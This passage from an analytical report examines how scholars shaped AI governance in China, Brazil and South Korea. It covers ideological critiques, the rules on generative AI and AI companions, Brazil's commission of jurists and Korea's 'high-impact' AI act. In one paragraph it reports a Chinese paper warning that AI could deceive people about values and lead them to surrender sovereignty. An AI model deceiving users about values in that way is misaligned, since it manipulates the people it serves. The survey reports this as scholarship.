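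*The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Cugurullo of Trinity College Dublin, appeared in Chinese translation in 2026 and makes a related argument. It calls the idea of AI escaping human control a myth and objects that a few powerful people control AI through undemocratic decisions. But Cugurullo wants citizens to be able to steer AI or stop its development, while Liu relies on the Party. Liu writes that algorithms under Party leadership will "necessarily" meet the needs of the great majority, but gives no example of a public system that did so or failed to. Liu also analyzes the incentives of companies critically, but not those of officials.

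Not all Chinese scholars share Liu's view of machines. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, Sun and Wang propose treating humans and AI as two subjects in balance. They warn that values could flow from machines to people in three stages: deception about values, the surrender of sovereignty and "reverse colonization". Their framing is openly anthropomorphic. Sun works in the student affairs department of a university Party committee, so political position evidently does not determine whether a Chinese scholar describes AI as a person.

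### Whose values a chatbot conveys

*The Ideological Metaphors of Generative AI* (Yang, 2025), published in *Studies on Marxism*, focuses on values hidden in the technology. Yang, a researcher in Zhejiang University's School of Philosophy, borrows George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's definition of metaphor as understanding one thing through another. Yang uses the term more broadly, counting a technical feature as a metaphor if it conveys a view of the world without stating it.

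Yang describes four of these metaphors. Letting AI do our thinking implies that every problem has a technical solution. Constant data collection implies that a person counts only when converted into data. Algorithms that nobody can inspect make political bias look objective and help populists present false information as the voice of the people. The dominance of Western models implies that Western culture is the standard, which Yang calls digital colonialism. Yang cites a white paper from Alibaba's research institute, according to which 59.8 percent of internet text is in English and only 1.3 percent in Chinese.

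The second half of the article links four features of AI to concrete dangers:

- Chatbots that imitate people break thinking into fragments and weaken shared social norms.
- Biased training data reproduce inequality and make Marxism less visible, which reduces its authority.
- Recommendation algorithms trap people among similar opinions and destroy social consensus.
- Deepfakes can rewrite collective memory. For example, Western countries could use invented scenes to present colonial rule as the spread of civilization.

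Yang blames "digital capitalism", an alliance of technology companies and capital, and names Microsoft and OpenAI. Yang's evidence is uneven. The language figures show an imbalance in the text available for training, but Yang does not test whether this makes models give different political answers. To show that training data are biased, Yang cites an algorithm used in American courts that was 45 percent more likely to rate African Americans as high-risk, but that algorithm predicts crime and does not generate text. Much of the remaining support is quotation from Marx and later theorists.

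As remedies, Yang wants developers to select training data with mainstream ideology as the core standard and to build guidance on socialist values into chatbots. Yang also praises DeepSeek and other Chinese models for combining visible value labels with "implicit" encoding of values. Yet Yang's main complaint about Western AI is that it shapes people's values without their noticing. Yang evidently objects less to this method than to the values that Western companies promote with it.

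Yang also lists the idea that AI will replace humanity among the "erroneous" currents of thought that contribute to ideological risk. Western writers on existential risk usually examine that idea as a prediction, while Yang treats its spread as a danger in itself.

### The authors' case and their incentives

These authors start from the reasonable premise that no AI system is neutral, because people choose its data and decide which answers are good. A country that relies on foreign systems therefore imports some of those choices. They argue that if a few companies select what hundreds of millions of people read, the public loses some of its power to decide how to live, and a government has a duty to protect the public. In their view, official ideology represents the common interest, so defending it against private profit and foreign pressure also defends the public. Critics of digital colonialism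 outside China accept much of this argument, but not the claim that one party's ideology represents everyone.

These papers do not reject AI either. In *Ideological Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Kong and Hou (2024) think it can help by breaking up information monopolies and reaching more people. *On the Triple Implication of Ideological Attribute of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI as a product of capital but rejects blind resistance to it. Neither paper proposes anything like the moratorium that Federspiel and colleagues wanted.

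Political incentives make it hard to read this literature as independent opinion. Liu acknowledges a grant from the National Social Science Fund for a project on preventing ideological risk in the age of AI. Chu lists a provincial education grant for improving "ideological and political" work at universities. Hong and Zhai (2024), who mapped research on online ideology, open with Xi Jinping's statement that controlling it means protecting the country's sovereignty and political power. They describe such research as an important reference for the state's ideological work.

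A government grant does not by itself discredit a conclusion. Bareis and colleagues had German government funding to study existential risk from AI and still played down the danger. A Chinese author might likewise publish an article arguing that the ideological risk is small. But a Chinese journal seems very unlikely to print the argument that official ideology deserves to lose some of its authority, and the removal of Lao's article suggests that such an article could be taken down. We can therefore infer very little about what Chinese scholars believe from the absence of such articles.

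No one knows how much these pressures changed what any particular author wrote. Researchers could compare articles with and without state grants, or compare what the same scholars publish in Chinese and foreign journals. Until someone does, the disagreements in this literature are better evidence of independent thought than its points of agreement. Liu and Sun's disagreement about machines as subjects is a good example because neither view challenges the Party.

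## From Chinese scholarship to Chinese regulation

Chinese scholars can influence the country's AI rules by sitting on expert committees, advising regulators, writing parts of a draft or commenting on public drafts. They also publish articles that explain and defend finished rules. A reader who does not check the dates can mistake such an article for evidence of influence.

### Committees, drafts and comments

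China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which belongs to both the Communist Party and the government and mainly controls online content. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how the CAC wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms (2021) and on synthetic media such as deepfakes (2022). The CAC has limited expertise in the technical and legal details of AI, so it relies heavily on outsiders and may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation. Some only offer general ideas, but others write parts of the text, occasionally as members of a formal "expert drafting small group". The CAC does not always publish the names of these advisers, though some scholars publicize their own role.

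The bureau drafting a regulation collects comments first from the CAC's other bureaus, then from other ministries, and then from the public. It revises the text and consults the ministries again before the final version appears. Outsiders usually see only the public draft and the final text. They can check whether a public comment changed anything, but they can't see what a scholar advised before the public draft unless someone talks about it.

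The Ministry of Science and Technology has a standing committee on AI governance, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German think tank on China, its seven members included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. The committee drafted the ministry's 2019 principles for AI governance, so these scholars helped write the principles in addition to advising the ministry, but the principles are not legally binding.

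MERICS found that academics seemed to be gaining influence but questioned how far they could directly change policy. Zhu was also unsure. The binding rules on algorithms matched Chinese scholars' calls for legislation, but they also came while the government was tightening its control over technology companies.

### Delivery drivers, deepfakes and a registry

The best evidence of academic influence on these rules comes from sociology. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Zheng Guanghai of Central China Normal University and other researchers had spent years surveying food-delivery drivers, whose routes, deadlines and pay are set by algorithms. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* drew on their work in a viral exposé about drivers who ran red lights to meet impossible deadlines. The CAC's draft of August 2021 required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled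 by algorithms. Advisers who helped with the draft told Sheehan that the article and the public anger had prompted this clause.

The clause has little to do with online content, so the CAC probably would not have thought of it alone. It may have been following China's cabinet, the State Council, which had called for fairer delivery algorithms a month earlier, but that call also came after the article. The sociologists still needed a journalist and a public outcry to reach the regulator. Drivers who pressed their own case fared worse, because police often detained their strike leaders.

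The clearest case of adopted wording came from the technology company Tencent. In May 2020, its research institute published a report calling "deepfake" an unscientific term that stigmatized a useful technology. The report proposed "deep synthesis", a phrase that had never appeared in Chinese state media. In January 2022, the CAC used it in its draft on synthetic media. Sheehan could not establish how the phrase reached the draft, but a coincidence is very unlikely. The new term may have had a drawback for Tencent, because it is broader than "deepfake" and also covers AI-written text and image enhancement.

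The origin of China's algorithm registry, in which companies must file information about certain algorithms, is harder to establish. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for such a registry in 2016, five years before the rule. But China already had registries for websites, books and construction projects, and an expert the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies. Even if Liu inspired the registry, it only partly does what he wanted, which was for companies to disclose their algorithms so that society could oversee them. The CAC publishes only a fraction of what it collects.

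### "Harmonious symbiosis" at UNESCO

Zeng Yi tried to put an idea from Chinese philosophy into an international agreement. Zeng regards human-centered AI ethics as "somewhat short-sighted", partly because future systems might become conscious or become moral agents. In that case, people would have to adapt to living with AI as well as control it. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020) calls this vision "Harmonious AI". The 2019 Beijing AI Principles, with Zeng as leading author, similarly call for "optimizing symbiosis" between people and AI.

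In March 2020, UNESCO set up an expert group to draft a recommendation on AI ethics. Zeng was one of its 24 members, according to *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022), a page from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs. The group's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (UNESCO, September 2020) named Zeng's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles in its preamble, alongside other frameworks such as the Montreal Declaration.

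The governments of 102 member states then negotiated over the experts' draft, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). The version they agreed on in June, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), no longer mentions Zeng's principles. The negotiators also removed the names of similar frameworks by the European Union, the OECD and private organizations, so they were not singling out Zeng.

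The dispute over the recommendation's values was sharper. Zeng had proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value. Zhu recounts that several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved, but others would not accept the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind". The second term is a Chinese foreign policy slogan. The negotiators settled on "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the text on November 23, 2021 (*Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

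Zhu nevertheless sees Chinese influence in a passage stating that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment. Experts from various countries reportedly agreed, but Zhu's source for this is *China Science Daily*, a newspaper overseen by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which employs Zeng. The passage also omits the most distinctive part of the proposal, the inclusion of AI among the parties that should coexist. Without it, the passage expresses a concern for nature that many environmental ethicists share.

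Zeng's idea fared better in China. The first of the science ministry's 2019 principles is "harmony and friendliness", and Zeng sat on the committee that drafted them. Even this wording is weak evidence of his influence, since the Party had used "harmony" as a slogan for years.

### The 2023 measures on generative AI

The CAC finished its rules on deep synthesis five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It soon decided that it needed new ones, and published draft measures on generative AI on April 11, 2023. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, warned that some of the draft's demands might be impossible to meet, because language models learn from huge amounts of text from the internet and sometimes make false statements. The final version, published that July, is much less restrictive:

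| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist values | Content must "embody" them | Providers and users must "uphold" them |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
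| Dependence | Providers must guard against overreliance and addiction among users | The duty covers only users who are minors |
| Research | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the service is not offered to the public |

Scholars and companies both took part in the debate that took place between the two versions, and companies had an obvious interest in softer rules. Officials also wanted China to lead the world in AI, and could see without scholars' advice that an impossible standard would get in the way. The changes therefore cannot be credited to scholars without evidence of who asked for what.

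The clause on socialist values, which survived the revision, did not come from the papers on ideological risk discussed in the previous section. Most of those papers appeared in 2024 or 2025, after the measures were final. Liu Jianhua's article appeared in November 2022, five months before the draft, but the CAC's 2021 rules already required algorithms to respect "mainstream value orientations". Sheehan calls the 2023 clause "boilerplate", standard text that regulators copy from one rule to the next.

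The rules more likely influenced the scholars than the reverse. In October 2023, more than a year before Yang proposed selecting training data by ideology, a Chinese standards body proposed numerical tests for this kind of control. According to Sheehan, less than 4 percent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. Yang largely supplied a philosophical justification for a policy the government already had. The much older Chinese literature on online ideology may have helped form that policy years earlier, but nobody has traced the 2023 clause to it.

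### The 2026 measures on human-like AI

The CAC published draft measures on human-like AI interaction services on December 27, 2025. The CAC and four other departments issued the final version on April 10, 2026, and it took effect on July 15.

The draft covered products that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and "engage in emotional interaction with humans". *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) pointed out that this could include nearly every public chatbot, since most will respond emotionally if a user prompts them to. According to *The Extension of Norms in AI Governance* (Chen, 2026), an essay in the newspaper *Legal Daily*, the final definition requires the emotional interaction to be "sustained". This probably excludes a chatbot that consoles someone once while helping with a tax form, which the draft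 would have covered, but clearly includes a companion app that talks to the same lonely person every night.

The measures ban flattering users excessively or inducing them to become dependent. Providers must tell users they are talking to an AI, let them leave easily, protect their data and remind them if they seem too dependent. *Improving the Protection of Rights in Human-Like Interaction Services* (Cui, 2026), in the same newspaper, explains that Article 13 requires providers to take steps to help users in extreme situations and to contact their guardian or emergency contact. Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or virtual partners.

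Some of these duties differ from the draft. The draft described by Singer and Sheehan let minors use "emotional companionship services" with a guardian's permission, so the ban on virtual partners is stricter. The draft also required a human employee to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. Cui's account of Article 13 does not mention a takeover, which suggests that regulators softened this duty. Companies probably objected to it too, because running such a service for millions of users would be very difficult.

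The measures treat human-likeness as a property of a product, while Bareis and colleagues and other critics of anthropomorphic framing usually treat it as a mistake in how the product is described. These positions are compatible, because a product can "simulate" a personality without having one. Changing "the chatbot loves her" to "the chatbot produces affectionate sentences" would not change the company's duties, since the user could become dependent either way. Chen sees the required notice that the user is talking to an AI as restating the boundary between people and machines.

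This approach requires a way to recognize human-likeness in a product. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who belongs to the CAC's technical standards group, TC260, proposed three criteria while the rule was still a draft:

- The system has an emotion-recognition function, and it is switched on.
- The results of that function affect the system's answers.
- The system has a "structured empathetic style".

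A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met any two of these criteria. This test is more precise than the draft's definition, but it could cover too much. A customer-service program that detects anger and offers a refund in response meets the first two criteria, though hardly anyone will grow attached to it. The first criterion is also hard to apply to a language model, which can pick up a user's mood from the text without a separate function that anyone could switch on or off.

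Hong made the proposal early enough to influence the rule and, as a member of TC260, had access to the people writing the technical details. The final definition, as Chen reports it, contains none of the three criteria. They could still appear in the accompanying standard, for which TC260 had invited submissions by February 2026. If the standard includes the two-out-of-three test, that will be strong evidence that Hong influenced how the rule works.

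### Where the concern about dependence came from

Chinese scholars worried about emotional attachment to machines long before the draft. Some of the articles Zhu reviewed warned that older people with robot companions would have less contact with other people. Around the same time, researchers sponsored by the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied the ethical problems of bringing robots into families. Guo Rui, a scholar at Renmin University who advises the government, wrote a book whose examples include sex robots, according to MERICS.

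The draft addressed similar problems, for instance by prohibiting AI systems from imitating an elderly user's relatives. But neither Zhu nor MERICS identifies a phrase, definition or remedy that the CAC took from these scholars.

The closest earlier wording is in a standards body's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which listed "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" as a risk in September 2025, three months before the draft. Singer and Sheehan attribute the listing to American news. Chinese policy discussions often cited the case of a Florida teenager who died by suicide after becoming emotionally attached to a character on Character.AI.

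Older Chinese rules are another likely source. China already limited how long minors could play video games and required mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode", which the draft extended to AI companions. The 2023 measures had also mentioned addiction to AI. A California law on companion chatbots, passed in October 2025, requires a reminder to take a break after three hours, and the Chinese draft required one after two. Singer and Sheehan suspect that such similarities are not coincidental, because Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely.

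The evidence that psychology or medicine contributed is weaker still. The ban on flattery resembles psychiatrists' warnings that agreeable chatbots can reinforce delusions, but the same complaint had already appeared in lawsuits and news reports. The draft's main terms, "dependence" and "addiction", were also already in use in the rules on games and the internet. Chinese psychologists may well have advised the CAC in private, but no published document connects a particular psychological or medical paper to the measures.

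### Scholars on the finished rule

*Legal Daily* published the essays by Chen and Cui, both of Beijing Institute of Technology, on November 26, 2026. The CAC had issued the measures more than seven months earlier, so neither essay could have influenced the text. Chen mainly defends the measures, while Cui mainly argues for additions, which could still influence a standard or a later revision.

Chen presents the measures as the third stage in China's regulation of AI, which dealt first with data, algorithms and networks, then with content, and now with relationships between people and machines. Chen argues that checking each message separately is not enough, because a thousand harmless messages can add up to emotional manipulation. A companion that never tires or disagrees may also weaken a person's ability to form relationships with other people. Even if a user chooses such a companion freely,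 Chen doubts that the choice remains autonomous once the product has weakened the user's ability to leave.

This is a serious argument, and it explains why a notice that "this is an AI" may not protect someone who already knows that. But it could also justify overriding almost any choice that a regulator considers unhealthy. Chen warns against such well-meaning overreach. For adults, Chen favors reminders, more user control and a guaranteed way to leave over forcing them to stop. Chen offers no evidence about how often companions weaken relationships, and for some lonely people, talking to one may make it easier to talk to other people.

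Scholars also publish officially sanctioned praise for new rules. Singer and Sheehan report that after the CAC issued a rule on labeling AI-generated content, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan wrote one such commentary, welcoming a "new stage of refined regulation". Zhang is also one of the scholars Sheehan singled out in 2023 for contributing to the debate on AI governance. Because the same person can shape one rule and merely defend another, a scholar's reputation as an adviser is weak evidence of where a particular clause came from.

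Cui finds the measures too vague in several places. For example, they ban emotional manipulation without defining it precisely. Cui suggests starting with specific bans on making users feel guilty for leaving and on using promises of an exclusive relationship to get them to spend irrationally. An inspector could check for a message such as "If you go, I'll be all alone" far more easily than for "manipulation" in general.

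Cui also wants services that offer emotional counseling to disclose that they have no professional qualifications, in addition to telling users that they are AI. Users should be able to turn down features that strengthen the bond, and Cui argues that confiding in a chatbot should not count as permission to use the conversation for training or marketing. The draft would have required each user's separate consent for training, but Singer and Sheehan expected regulators to soften or remove that provision because it would hurt Chinese companies. Cui's request suggests that the final measures do not fully settle the question of consent.

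Another gap is that users who have been harmed have trouble proving how a chatbot worked, because the company holds the records. Chinese law presumes that a company is at fault when it violates personal data rights, but the user still has to prove the damage and its cause. Cui therefore proposes letting courts use technical reports and conversation logs that regulators have collected. But Cui would not allow compensation for ordinary emotional discomfort or make every company involved in building a chatbot automatically liable.

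Monitoring is the hardest problem. Cui wants companies to assess continuously whether users are becoming dependent and to intervene more strongly as the risk grows. Under Cui's proposal, a person would review the system's mistakes, and companies could not use safety as an excuse to collect unnecessary data. But a company cannot judge whether someone is becoming dependent without analyzing intimate conversations, so better protection against dependence will usually mean less privacy. Neither essay proposes limits on the government's access to these conversations. Sheehan found the same imbalance in the earlier rules, which protect Chinese citizens from companies but not from the party-state.

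## Legal scholars and the AI laws of Brazil and South Korea

Brazil and South Korea have each drafted a single law for AI in general, whereas China regulates AI one type of service at a time. South Korea's law took full effect in January 2026, while Brazil's is still a bill. Legal scholars worked on both texts, which borrow heavily from the European Union's AI Act. This is awkward for Brazil because an influential group of Latin American scholars regards dependence on richer countries as one of the main dangers of AI.

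### AI as colonial power

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano argued that colonizers ranked peoples and their knowledge, and that this ranking outlasted colonial rule. He called it the "coloniality of power", and later scholars have applied the idea to data and AI.

In *Colonialismo de datos*, a 2019 article in the Mexican journal *Virtualis*, the British media scholar Nick Couldry and the Mexican-born Ulises Mejias argue that companies now treat records of people's daily lives as free for the taking, as colonial powers treated land and minerals. They have also compared the terms of service that users accept without reading to the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read out to Indigenous people who could not understand it.

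The argument also covers labor. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada studied the instructions that clients give to data workers in Latin America, who label the examples AI learns from. Clients decided in advance what counted as a correct label, and workers who depended on the pay had little chance to object. Liu Weibing also emphasized annotators' labor but blamed capital rather than colonial history.

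Brazilian authors often stress dependence on foreign companies. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, who co-edited the collection *Colonialismo de dados* (2021), has criticized Brazilian public institutions for keeping their data on American companies' servers. In *Colonialismo digital* (2023), Deivison Faustino and Walter Lippold draw on the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon. They describe a few technology companies dividing up the world and mining poorer countries for data.

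Paola Ricaurte, who works in Mexico, argues that systems built on data impose one way of understanding the world and deny the others. For example, what a farming community knows about its soil will not reach a chatbot if nobody has written it down.

One objection is that this stretches the word "colonialism" too far. Colonizers conquered, enslaved and killed people, but nobody forces a student in Bogotá to open a chatbot. Companies also collect data from people in California, so it is hard to see what is colonial about doing it in Colombia. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing the function of colonialism, which was to seize resources on a vast scale, and not its violence. That answers the point about force better than the point about California. The term is most useful where inequality between countries explains the problem, as with badly paid data work or a government that cannot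 move its records off a foreign server, and it adds little to a privacy complaint that a Californian could also make.

This framing is strongly moralized, since it presents AI as part of a historical wrong, but it does not treat AI as a person, because companies and governments do the taking. To measure how common the framing is, researchers would do better to search SciELO and Redalyc, two databases of mostly Latin American open-access journals, than Scopus or Web of Science. They would also need several search terms, because some authors write "colonialismo de datos" and others "colonialidad" or "extractivismo".

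### Brazil's commission of jurists

On February 17, 2022, the president of Brazil's Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to write a replacement for three existing AI bills. The chair's closing speech, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), lists all 18 members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was the rapporteur and presented the text. The other members included Danilo Doneda, who had helped write Brazil's data protection law, and Cláudia Lima Marques, a consumer law expert.

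Computer scientists took part only as invited speakers. The commission held four days of hearings in April and May 2022 with more than 50 experts and received 102 written submissions. The speakers included Tarcízio Silva, who writes about algorithmic racism; Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group; and employees of Google and Meta.

In June the commission held a two-day international seminar. Only one of its 26 speakers, María Paz Canales of Derechos Digitales, represented a Latin American organization. At least ten came from European institutions, including two officials from the European Commission, which had proposed the AI Act the year before.

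Five subgroups then worked on different parts of the draft. At the meeting on December 1, 2022, Mendes thanked the subgroups' coordinators, including Doneda, for producing several of the draft's chapters (transcript in Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). She said the draft had three pillars: rights for people affected by AI, levels of risk, and duties for companies.

The draft banned three uses as "excessive risk":

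- subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger their health or safety
- systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, to the same effect
- universal scoring of people by public authorities based on their social behavior or personality

A longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, medical diagnosis and criminal investigation, would be subject to extra requirements, including testing and measures against discriminatory bias. Police could use real-time facial recognition only if a separate federal law allowed it.

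The rights did not depend on the level of risk. Anyone affected by an AI system could ask for an explanation and would be protected from discrimination, and people could contest decisions that significantly affected them. Mendes said the commission had paid close attention to discrimination because Brazil is a very unequal society with structural racism. The draft also required companies to have an inclusive team design high-risk systems.

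The draft therefore reflects the concern about racism, but the concern about foreign dependence is much harder to find in it. None of its twelve principles mentions national control over data or technology, and the principle of "self-determination" refers to individuals' freedom to decide. Although the commission heard from scholars and activists who study AI's effects on Latin America, its draft addresses how AI systems affect individuals rather than who owns the systems.

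### How much of the draft came from Europe

The draft's definition of AI is the clearest case of borrowed wording. It describes a system that infers how to achieve "a given set of objectives" using machine learning "and/or" logic and knowledge representation. EU governments used almost the same wording in their late 2022 version of the AI Act. Other phrases, about degrees of autonomy and "virtual or real" environments, match the 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*, the lawyers Palhares and Villela (2023) also name OECD recommendations as a basis for the commission's report.

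The three bans and most of the high-risk list closely follow the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Mendes said that many written submissions had asked for bans, which may have persuaded the Brazilian commission to include some, but these three more likely came from the European proposal. RedeGN's opinion piece *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* also describes the draft as strongly inspired by Europe.

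But the commission adapted the European proposal to Brazil. The proposal used the word "user" for a company or public body that uses an AI system. Mendes explained that in Brazil the word suggests a consumer, so the commission wrote "operator" instead. She also noted that the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups resembled existing prohibitions in Brazil's consumer code.

The evidence of local origins is strongest for the chapter on rights. The 2021 European proposal had no comparable list of individual rights, while Brazil's data protection law already let people request a review of automated decisions. Doneda and other members had spent years writing about that law. But that law was partly modeled on European data protection law, so the chapter's origins are also partly European.

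### From the draft to a pending bill

Pacheco introduced the draft as bill 2338 in May 2023, and a temporary Senate committee then reworked it. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), the bill attracted nearly 200 amendments before the parties reached a deal and the full Senate approved it on December 10, 2024.

Senators narrowed the jurists' draft in at least two ways. They gave only people affected by high-risk systems the rights to an explanation, a challenge and human review. They also dropped the draft's rules on liability and left most claims for damages to existing civil and consumer law. Shortly before the vote, they removed social media recommendation systems, which the committee had added to the jurists' draft, from the high-risk list. But they extended the bans, for instance to autonomous weapons.

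A week before the vote, Brasil de Fato named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents. The narrower rights and the change on social media suited these companies. Lobbying is therefore a plausible cause, but proving it would require their submissions or an account from someone who took part in the deal.

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on March 17, 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). A special committee there held 12 more hearings between May and September, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) analyzed. Commission member Bruno Bioni co-founded that organization, so it has a stake in the outcome.

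By May 2026, the deputies were also due to consider a companion bill from the government that would create a national system for regulating AI. A commentary in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that the main bill promises businesses predictability but might create unpredictability. In June, Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had ruled out a vote that week and wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate first. It also reported that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on August 25, during an election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The bill that the jurists' work shaped has therefore not yet become law.

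### South Korea's "high-impact" AI

In South Korea, drafting began in the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also regulates telecommunications and which assigned the work to one of its agencies. Between 2020 and 2023, the ministry also set up four successive task forces, made up mainly of lawyers in private practice, scholars and other experts. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed.

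Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is a critic of the policymaking but has also taken part in it, advising the ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU and now serving on the presidential council for AI strategy. Park believes the ministry chose a general law partly to extend its own authority and partly to win over activists and progressive lawmakers. The first motive is Park's interpretation, but the second fits the record of the negotiations.

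A first version of the law expired in the National Assembly on May 29, 2024, without being passed. It contained the principle "allow first, regulate later", under which companies could generally launch AI products before any rules applied. Activist groups opposed the principle, and in 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it. The commission also wanted the bill to follow the EU's AI Act more closely, according to an earlier article by Park, *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023).

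*Defining risk in AI legislation* (2024), by Jongheon Kim, who works at a research institute in France, argues that South Korean lawmakers tend to rank competitiveness above preventing harm to society because the country has long treated information technology as an engine of growth. As a result, the debate looks like a choice between promoting AI and restraining it. Kim calls for more caution and for discussion of a wider range of risks.

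Kim's description also fits the law that the Assembly passed seven months later. Park notes that it has more provisions promoting AI than regulating it, and the ministry calls it "pro-innovation". Do Hyun Park and colleagues, in *A Tough Balancing Act*, similarly credit the government with taking the lead on AI policy since the mid-2010s. But Sangchul Park describes the law as a political trade that combined support for industry with new duties so that each side got something.

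The new version dropped "allow first, regulate later" and replaced the term "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI". Lee Hae-min, an opposition lawmaker who had worked at Google, proposed the new term. In Asia Business Daily's interview *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, Lee said the law should protect everyone AI affects, including people who never use it, such as a celebrity whose voice a company uses to train a voice model.

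"Impact" suggests a different idea of danger from "risk". A risk is something that might go wrong, but a system can have a great impact even when it works as intended, for instance by correctly rejecting a loan application. "Impact" also sounds less alarming, since an impact can be good. But the change of name made little practical difference. Lee conceded that the two terms cover much the same industries, and the act's definition still includes AI that poses a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

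To count as high-impact, a system must also operate in a listed area. These include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric evidence in criminal investigations, hiring, loans, public services and student assessment. The government can add others by decree, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. For high-impact systems, companies must manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users and provide human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

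Unlike the EU's law and Brazil's bill, South Korea's act bans no uses of AI. Asked about this, Lee said "you cannot regulate imagination", which is a weak reply because the EU had already banned specific practices. The lack of bans was one of Korean activists' main objections. An article from APC, an international network of digital rights groups, also criticizes the act's low penalties, its exemption for national defense and its lack of remedies for people harmed by AI.

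Industry, by contrast, mostly objected that the act was too strict. Startups complained about the burden, and an American software association asked for narrower duties. Korean companies such as Naver, which has about 63 percent of the country's search market, welcomed the act's support for industry but not its regulation. Park thinks the survival of these companies helped South Korea depart from the EU model. Brazilian critics of digital colonialism would recognize the reasoning that a country with its own technology companies has more freedom to choose its rules.

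### Whom the Korean act protects

The act defines people affected by AI but gives them very little protection. Most of its duties protect "users", meaning those who receive an AI product or service. The ministry's guidelines treat a business as a user if it uses AI made by someone else. The table compares the parties when an employer uses another company's software to choose staff.

| Party | EU AI Act | Brazil's 2022 draft | South Korea's act, as the ministry reads it |
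|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Has duties | Has duties | Has duties |
| Employer | Has duties | Has duties | Protected as a user |
| Job applicant | Protected | Has individual rights | Mostly unprotected |

The result is close to the opposite of what Lee wanted. A job applicant is the kind of affected person "high-impact" was meant to cover, but most of the protection goes to the employer. The main exception is the impact assessment, which considers people's fundamental rights, but companies only have to "endeavor" to carry one out. Brazil's jurists avoided this confusion between users and affected people by rejecting the word "user".

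The ministry also narrowed the high-impact category. Its guidelines include hiring software only if it is fully automated. Officials said that few current systems qualify apart from highly automated self-driving cars, and that the rules are aimed at future risks. The guidelines thus treat the danger as coming from machines that act without people. But an applicant can lose a job because of a biased ranking just as easily when a busy manager approves it.

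In November 2025, critics called the draft decree that implements the act "virtually non-existent" regulation, while companies said it would hurt competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The act is in force, but it has hardly been tested because the ministry has promised at least a year without fines and with few investigations.

### Committees, citations and borrowed wording

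Brazil's commission is the strongest example so far of scholars influencing a text through committee membership. Its members wrote the draft, and the Senate published their names, the hearings and the transcripts. China's internet regulator does not always name its advisers. Brazil would probably still have an AI bill without these jurists, since the Chamber of Deputies had already passed one, but its contents would be different.

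Access had much less effect in South Korea. Scholars sat on the ministry's task forces, but no published record attributes any clause to them, and the ministry rejected Park's advice when it chose the EU's approach. By Park's own account, he has had more success since the act passed, when a subcommittee he chaired at a scholarly association wrote a prototype for Item 34 of the government's AI Action Plan. Item 34 instructs the ministry to prepare amendments but does not itself change the law. The government amended the act's decree on July 20, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Comparing later amendments with the subcommittee's text would show how much of it the government kept.

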